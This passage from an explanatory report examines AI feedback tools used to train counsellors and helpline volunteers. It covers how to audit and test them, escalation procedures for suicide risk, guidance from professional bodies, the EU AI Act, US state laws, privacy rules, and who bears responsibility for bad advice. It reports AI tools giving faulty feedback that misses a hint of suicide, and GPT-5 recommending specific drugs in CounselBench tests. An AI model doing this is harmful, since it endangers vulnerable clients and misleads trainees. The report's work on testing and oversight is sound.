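Reviewers who check the logs weekly often miss the fault the first time, but they check again a week later. Reviewers who check after ten weeks are almost certain to find it, but by then 30 people have learned from the bad feedback and some have probably begun taking shifts. Three more volunteers learn from it each week until the developer corrects the tool or the programme switches the feedback off.

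The correction in Paul's case came 21 days after the session and may not fully undo what he learned, which is another reason to have him practise the conversation again rather than just read a message. When an AI suggests replies live, even a daily review would be too late for the client who received a bad one.

Tests can catch some faults before any trainee sees them. For *CounselBench*, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke known faults in AI answers to people seeking help. On the questions about medication, experts found that GPT-5 recommended specific drugs in 47% of its answers, while GPT-4 did so in none. An audit of the older model would therefore not have revealed this fault. A coaching programme could write similar test exchanges, with hints of suicide in many wordings, and run them before every update.

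The platform could then give the new version to ten volunteers and have a clinician read all their sessions the next day. A fault that affects one session in five would have an 89% chance of appearing in those ten sessions. The fault in the table, which affects one session in 40, would have a 22% chance, so it would probably reach the other volunteers before the regular audit found it.

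## Who is responsible for the advice under professional rules and law?

An audit can show that the tool gave Paul bad advice, but not who should be held responsible for it. Professional bodies hold supervisors responsible, a rule that works better for a doctoral student than for a volunteer who has no supervisor. The law protects real clients more than it protects trainees who practise with simulated ones. In the European Union, the legal position depends largely on whether a programme also uses the tool to evaluate its trainees.

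### What supervisors keep

Da Silva and colleagues sort the uses of AI in their 73 sources into four categories: playing patients, assessing trainees' performance, producing feedback that supports supervision, and analysing data from training and therapy sessions. They conclude that AI works best as a supplement, giving trainees more practice and feedback while a human continues to supervise them.

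In their view, supervisors should keep the work that connects a technique to a particular client and trainee. This includes case formulation (explaining what keeps a client's problems going and planning treatment accordingly), helping trainees with anxiety and distress, assessing clinical risk, and making ethical and cultural judgements. For example, a tool can suggest an explanation of a client's problems, but the supervisor should ask the trainee to defend and revise it using evidence from the case.

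Da Silva and colleagues call this an interpretation of limited evidence that doesn't mean a mix of human and AI supervision is better in all settings. The mix is still a sensible default, because mistakes in judging risk can lead to deaths and the review found no good evidence that software can take over that judgement.

Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, describe an experiment in which trainees in Gestalt therapy rated feedback on one case without knowing its source. GPT-4, instructed to act as an expert in that therapy, scored higher than an experienced supervisor on professional orientation and adaptability, but the supervisor scored higher on constructively identifying what to improve. The result is only suggestive because the experiment used one case and a small group from one programme. Still, a trainee who preferred the more polished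 feedback could miss the criticism they most needed.

Professional rules tie supervision to the care of clients. ASPPB (2020), the association of psychology licensing boards in the United States and Canada, lists monitoring client care and overseeing all client services among supervisors' responsibilities. The Psychological Society of Ireland (2024) defines supervision in its guidelines as relating to the observation and treatment of clients. Paul's practice with the simulated Denise seems to fall outside that definition, because he isn't treating a real client. A programme therefore can't assume that its supervision rules cover trainees who practise alone, and should make someone responsible for that practice.

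### When a client may be in danger

Da Silva and colleagues want programmes to have a procedure for involving a human supervisor when AI-supported training reveals clinical risk or uncertainty, but they don't set one out. A usable procedure has to specify what triggers it, who responds and how quickly, as in the example below.

| What happens | Who acts | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A real client hints at suicide, violence or abuse | The trainee alerts the supervisor on shift, who joins the conversation or takes over | Immediately |
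| A simulated client hints at danger and the trainee doesn't ask about it | A trainer practises the conversation again with the trainee | Before the trainee's next contact with a real client |
| The trainee and the tool disagree about a client's safety | A supervisor decides and records the reason | Immediately for a real client, otherwise within two days |
| Practice leaves the trainee distressed | Someone who doesn't grade the trainee calls them | The same day, or immediately if the trainee may be in danger |

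The trigger should be what the client said, regardless of how the tool rated the reply. Since the script marks Denise's hint, the software can check whether Paul asked about it. If the check is inconclusive, the software should send the exchange to the trainer. This widens the exception to trainees' privacy described earlier, but the trainer needs to see only that exchange.

Real clients don't follow a script, so the trainee has to call for help at any hint of danger. The helpline should also search messages for warning signs in case the trainee misses one. Both methods will produce false alarms, so the supervisor on shift needs time to answer them. If no supervisor is on shift, a trainee shouldn't be taking conversations with real clients, however good the software is.

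The last row is there because practice can affect the trainee too. A trainee who has lost a relative to suicide may find a conversation with Denise hard to bear. In some studies, trainees felt less anxious after practising with AI, but according to da Silva and colleagues, this doesn't establish that AI can manage sustained distress.

### What professional bodies ask of trainees, supervisors and programmes

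The American Counseling Association's *AI Work Group Recommendations* advise students to check AI output against established counselling practice, avoid relying on it too much, and take care with private information. Checking would help a student who reads a false claim about a treatment, but it would help Paul only if he already knew to look up how to respond to a hint of suicide.

Cooper and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They wrote their report for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association (APA), though it is not APA policy. It has six principles:

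- AI should add to people's work without replacing them.
- A qualified human remains accountable.
- People must evaluate AI output critically.
- Use must be ethical and safe.
- Human relationships remain central.
- Learning and governance must continue as the technology changes.

Under the third principle, Cooper and colleagues warn that psychologists can miss omissions too, and that being aware of the problem is not enough. They want safeguards built into how people work, and recommend that, whenever feasible, psychologists reason independently before consulting AI.

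Supervisors have more detailed duties. The American Psychological Association's *APA Guidelines for Clinical Supervision in Health Service Psychology* (2025) describe the best performance the profession expects of psychologists who supervise students. They cover supervisors' competence, multicultural orientation, relationships, teaching, problems with a trainee's competence, and ethical and legal matters. The guidelines treat supervision as a distinct skill that requires its own training, so neither a good therapist nor a fluent AI tool automatically qualifies as a supervisor.

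The National Board for Certified Counselors, which certifies counsellors in the United States, addresses AI directly. Brinck, Soldner and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Perspective on Counseling Supervision*, list its directives for supervisors, who should:

- know which AI tools their supervisees use
- explain whether and how AI will be part of supervision
- cover its ethical use in the supervision agreement
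- consult an expert if they don't understand a system, and discuss it with supervisees
- record consultations about AI tools in their supervision notes.

The first directive would have helped the psychotherapy tutors in England who didn't know whether their trainees used AI. The agreement is also a good place for the escalation rule, because both people read it before anything goes wrong.

Cooper and colleagues warn that AI ratings should never be the only basis for a high-stakes decision, such as whether a trainee advances or needs remedial work. They also advise supervisors to be open about their own use of AI, since supervisors who use it privately may teach trainees to do the same.

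Cooper and colleagues recommend that programmes have a written AI policy, check vendors' contracts, and obtain meaningful consent. Students should first learn a skill without AI, and sometimes practise it that way afterwards. Programmes should also decide what trainees do when they disagree with the tool, since beginners may not know enough to judge whether it is right. The American Counseling Association calls for continuous training in AI for both counsellors and trainees. It also published a resource for educators in 2025, which Arizona State University's *Using AI to train future mental health clinicians* describes as practical guidance on making AI complement human supervision.

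Many programmes have not yet turned such advice into their own rules. *AI in Counseling*, a study of doctoral programmes in counsellor education, found only five with their own policies on generative AI. Most relied on university policies or guidance, which are unlikely to specify who is responsible when a simulated client mentions suicide.

Professional bodies outside America also place responsibility on the professional. The Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice* holds psychologists solely responsible for all outcomes and tells them to check a tool's accuracy before using it. The British Psychological Society recommends supervision from qualified and experienced professionals. But professional bodies write their guidance for their own members or licence holders. A volunteer-run helpline may have no psychologist or certified counsellor, and the company that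 built its tool may have none either.

### Is a coaching tool high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process".

A tool that grades trainees clearly belongs on this list. According to the Act's preamble, such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career. There is an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work and don't materially influence a decision. A tool whose scores examiners see before deciding which trainees may meet clients would probably not qualify for this exception.

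A tool used only for practice is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that a comment on one reply doesn't evaluate a learning outcome, since it doesn't establish what the trainee has learned and nobody's career depends on it. But the wording doesn't require a grade, and the tool assesses the reply and identifies what the trainee should work on, which closely resembles steering the learning process.

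The second argument fits the text better, at least for a tool that tracks progress. A system that profiles people can never use the exception for low-risk systems. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person, including their performance at work. A tool that stores Paul's empathy scores and uses them to choose his next exercise is probably profiling him. A tool that comments on a reply without keeping a score for him is more likely to fall outside the high-risk rules.

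A university can also change a tool's status by accident, for example if an instructor starts counting scores from a practice-only tool towards a final mark. If a deployer changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the Act treats the deployer as its provider. The university would then take on a developer's duties, such as managing risks and preparing technical documentation, for software it didn't build.

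The education rules may not apply to a helpline that trains its own volunteers, because they refer to training institutions. Another part of Annex III covers systems that evaluate people in work-related relationships. That part would probably apply to paid counsellors, but it is less clear whether it applies to volunteers.

Since February 2025, the Act has separately banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as their voice or face, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that marks a student down for sounding anxious is therefore likely to be illegal. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban allow AI to infer students' emotions in role-play exercises if the results can't affect their evaluation or certification.

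### Oversight, logs and the delay to December 2027

If a coaching tool is high-risk, the deployer must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must design the system so that these overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Paul can disregard advice, but he lacks the competence to find the gaps in it and the authority to switch the tool off. A programme that named him to oversee software that evaluates him would therefore not meet this standard.

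The deployer must also monitor the tool. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and suspend use. It must tell trainees when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

Deployers of a high-risk system must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The earlier example schedule, which deletes records three months after a course, would be too short for a five-week course. The programme could delete transcripts on that schedule and keep a record of events, such as times, versions and faults, for longer.

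The Act requires logs to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't require a coaching tool to store the client's exact words. A log can therefore comply with the Act and still be useless for Paul's case.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A programme that signs a three-year contract for a tool now should still ask the developer how it classifies the tool and who will keep the logs, because the duties will begin before the contract ends.

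New EU product liability rules apply sooner, to software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. They make developers liable for defects that cause injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. Developers can't use a contract to remove this liability towards the injured person, so a notice that advice is "only potential guidance" would not by itself protect them. A client hurt by a live suggestion would still have to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the harm, and courts have not yet decided when bad advice counts as a defect.

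### American laws on AI in therapy

An Illinois law of August 2025 lets licensed professionals use AI in mental health therapy for administrative and some supplementary tasks if they keep full responsibility for its output. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate therapeutic recommendations only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. *Ethical Uses of AI* (2026), a workshop handout, summarises the law as a ban on AI in mental health therapy, which is broader than what the statute prohibits.

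The Illinois law regulates services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. A simulated client has no mental health to treat, so Paul could practise with one without coming under the law.

Training with real clients is different, and the law could affect it in several ways:

- If AI assists with a session that someone records or transcribes, the client must first receive written notice of its purpose and consent.
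- A live suggestion may count as a therapeutic recommendation. A trainee without a licence can't give the required approval, and a supervisor can hardly approve each sentence while the client waits.
- Software that estimates a client's mood for the supervisor may be detecting emotions.

The Illinois law also exempts peer support, which it defines as non-clinical support from people with their own experience of mental illness or addiction. Some volunteer services may therefore be allowed to use live AI suggestions that a supervised clinic could not, even though their volunteers have less training and often no supervisor.

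Nevada's law, also from 2025, lets mental health providers use AI for administrative tasks but not in direct patient care. It probably rules out live AI suggestions in a clinic but still allows practice with simulated clients.

California's AB 489 regulates how AI tools are advertised and designed, but it doesn't require their advice to be good. Mancilla (2025), in *Review of Bills for Active Position Recommendations to the Board*, describes the bill as an attempt to stop AI from falsely implying that its care comes from a licensed person. The law took effect in January 2026. Because the final text also covers advice and assessments, it could apply to a coaching tool that presents itself as a licensed supervisor, even if every client is simulated.

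A programme in any other state can first check whether the law covers only services to real people and whether it treats an unlicensed trainee as a professional. The answers will usually show whether the law affects practice, supervised sessions or both.

### When a log becomes a health or student record

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers most clinics that bill electronically. Cooper and colleagues explain that if a vendor's tool handles identifiable patient information, the clinic must first sign a business associate agreement with the vendor. Ordinary terms of service do not meet this requirement. Even without a name, a prompt can identify a patient if it includes age, diagnosis, location and enough other detail.

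A practice log contains no patient information if the client is invented, but it does if Paul types in what a real caller told him and asks the tool how he should have answered. If the programme has approved the tool only for simulated clients, it should forbid this. A helpline that doesn't bill anyone may be outside HIPAA, but its callers' messages are just as sensitive, and state privacy laws may still apply.

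FERPA, the federal law on student records, applies to most American universities. Cooper and colleagues note that AI-generated data on a trainee's performance may become a protected education record. If it does, students can ask to inspect it, and the university has 45 days to comply. The university must not destroy the record while a request is pending, so software that automatically deletes old logs needs a way to pause deletion.

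A pseudonym doesn't necessarily exempt a record from FERPA, since the university keeps the list that connects T-0417 to Paul. The university needs Paul's consent or a legal exception, such as the one for companies that work under its direct control, before it sends his record to the developer.

One session can produce a record of the client's words in the clinic's file and a record of the trainee's scores in the university's. Which law applies to each record depends on where the supervision takes place and what information the tool receives. Cooper and colleagues recommend asking the university's lawyers about AI-generated performance data. If the log stores the scores and the client's words separately, the university can let a trainee see their scores without giving them a copy of what the client said.

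### Does "use your judgement" shift the blame?

The developers of CARE's feedback model told trainees to discard bad advice. Critics of similar policies argue that such instructions put the blame for a mistake on the person least able to prevent it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame when the technology fails, which protects its reputation.

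Elish discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors, although automation had shaped what they knew and how much they had practised flying by hand. Paul is in a similar position. He didn't choose the tool, can't look up its faults and has never seen its advice to other people, yet the label makes him responsible for filtering the advice he gets.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed software and harder to hold institutions accountable. He would require an institution to justify its use of an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Few coaching tools could meet these requirements, because nobody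 has measured how often trainee counsellors catch bad advice.

Paul may worry more about being dismissed by the helpline, or blaming himself for a client's death, than about legal liability. American federal law generally protects volunteers for non-profit organisations from personal liability for ordinary negligence, though the organisation can still be sued.

Experienced therapists are wary of accepting responsibility without control. Kuang, Pope and Zhang interviewed 18 practising therapists in the United States for *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. The therapists trusted AI mainly when they could control how it was used, and trusted it less when it took on high-stakes clinical judgements. They were also concerned about the lack of clear guidelines from organisations. A trainee whose course requires an AI tool has much less control than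 these therapists.

Defenders of the instruction can reply that learners in professional training always have to weigh advice, because textbooks go out of date, lecturers disagree and supervisors make mistakes. A trainee who accepts all advice will be a poor counsellor, and one who bears no responsibility for their choices may never learn to make them carefully.

There is good reason to teach trainees to question an AI tool, but that doesn't make them responsible for its faults. Trainees should also think about the advice a human supervisor gives them, but the supervisor still answers for it if it's bad. Cooper and colleagues write that supervisors keep full professional and ethical responsibility for their supervisees' clinical decisions, whatever technology they use. If a tool takes over some of the supervisor's work, someone other than the trainee still has to answer for the advice.

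If organisations are given more responsibility, a small helpline may decide that it can't afford the supervision and drop the tool, leaving its volunteers with no feedback. It could instead limit the tool to simulated clients and share a trainer and an auditor with other helplines.

The division below would meet most of the objection, because each party answers only for what it can control.

| Party | What it has to do | What it answers for |
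|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test each version, disclose known gaps and correct faults | Faults that reasonable testing would have found, and gaps it didn't disclose |
| Deployer | Choose a suitable tool, provide supervisors and auditors, and switch the tool off if necessary | Using the tool for the wrong people or tasks, or with nobody in charge |
| Supervisor | Respond to escalations and decide who is ready to meet clients | Those decisions, and the care of clients under their supervision |
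| Trainee | Think before reading the advice, report doubts and call for help if a client may be in danger | Ignoring clear instructions or hiding a mistake, but not failing to notice a fault in the tool |

The deployer also has to give supervisors enough time. If one supervisor has an hour a week for 40 trainees, the table only moves the blame from Paul to the supervisor. The helpline should count how many escalations arrive in a typical week and, if supervisors can't answer every one, stop admitting new trainees.

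In Paul's practice session, the developer would be responsible if it hadn't disclosed that the tool doesn't assess suicide risk. If it had, the helpline would be responsible for giving the tool to new volunteers without a trainer to cover the gap. Paul would practise the conversation again and face no penalty. With a real client, Paul would share responsibility if he recognised a hint like Denise's but ignored the rule to alert the supervisor on shift. If he alerted the supervisor and nobody answered, the helpline would be responsible for leaving the shift uncovered.
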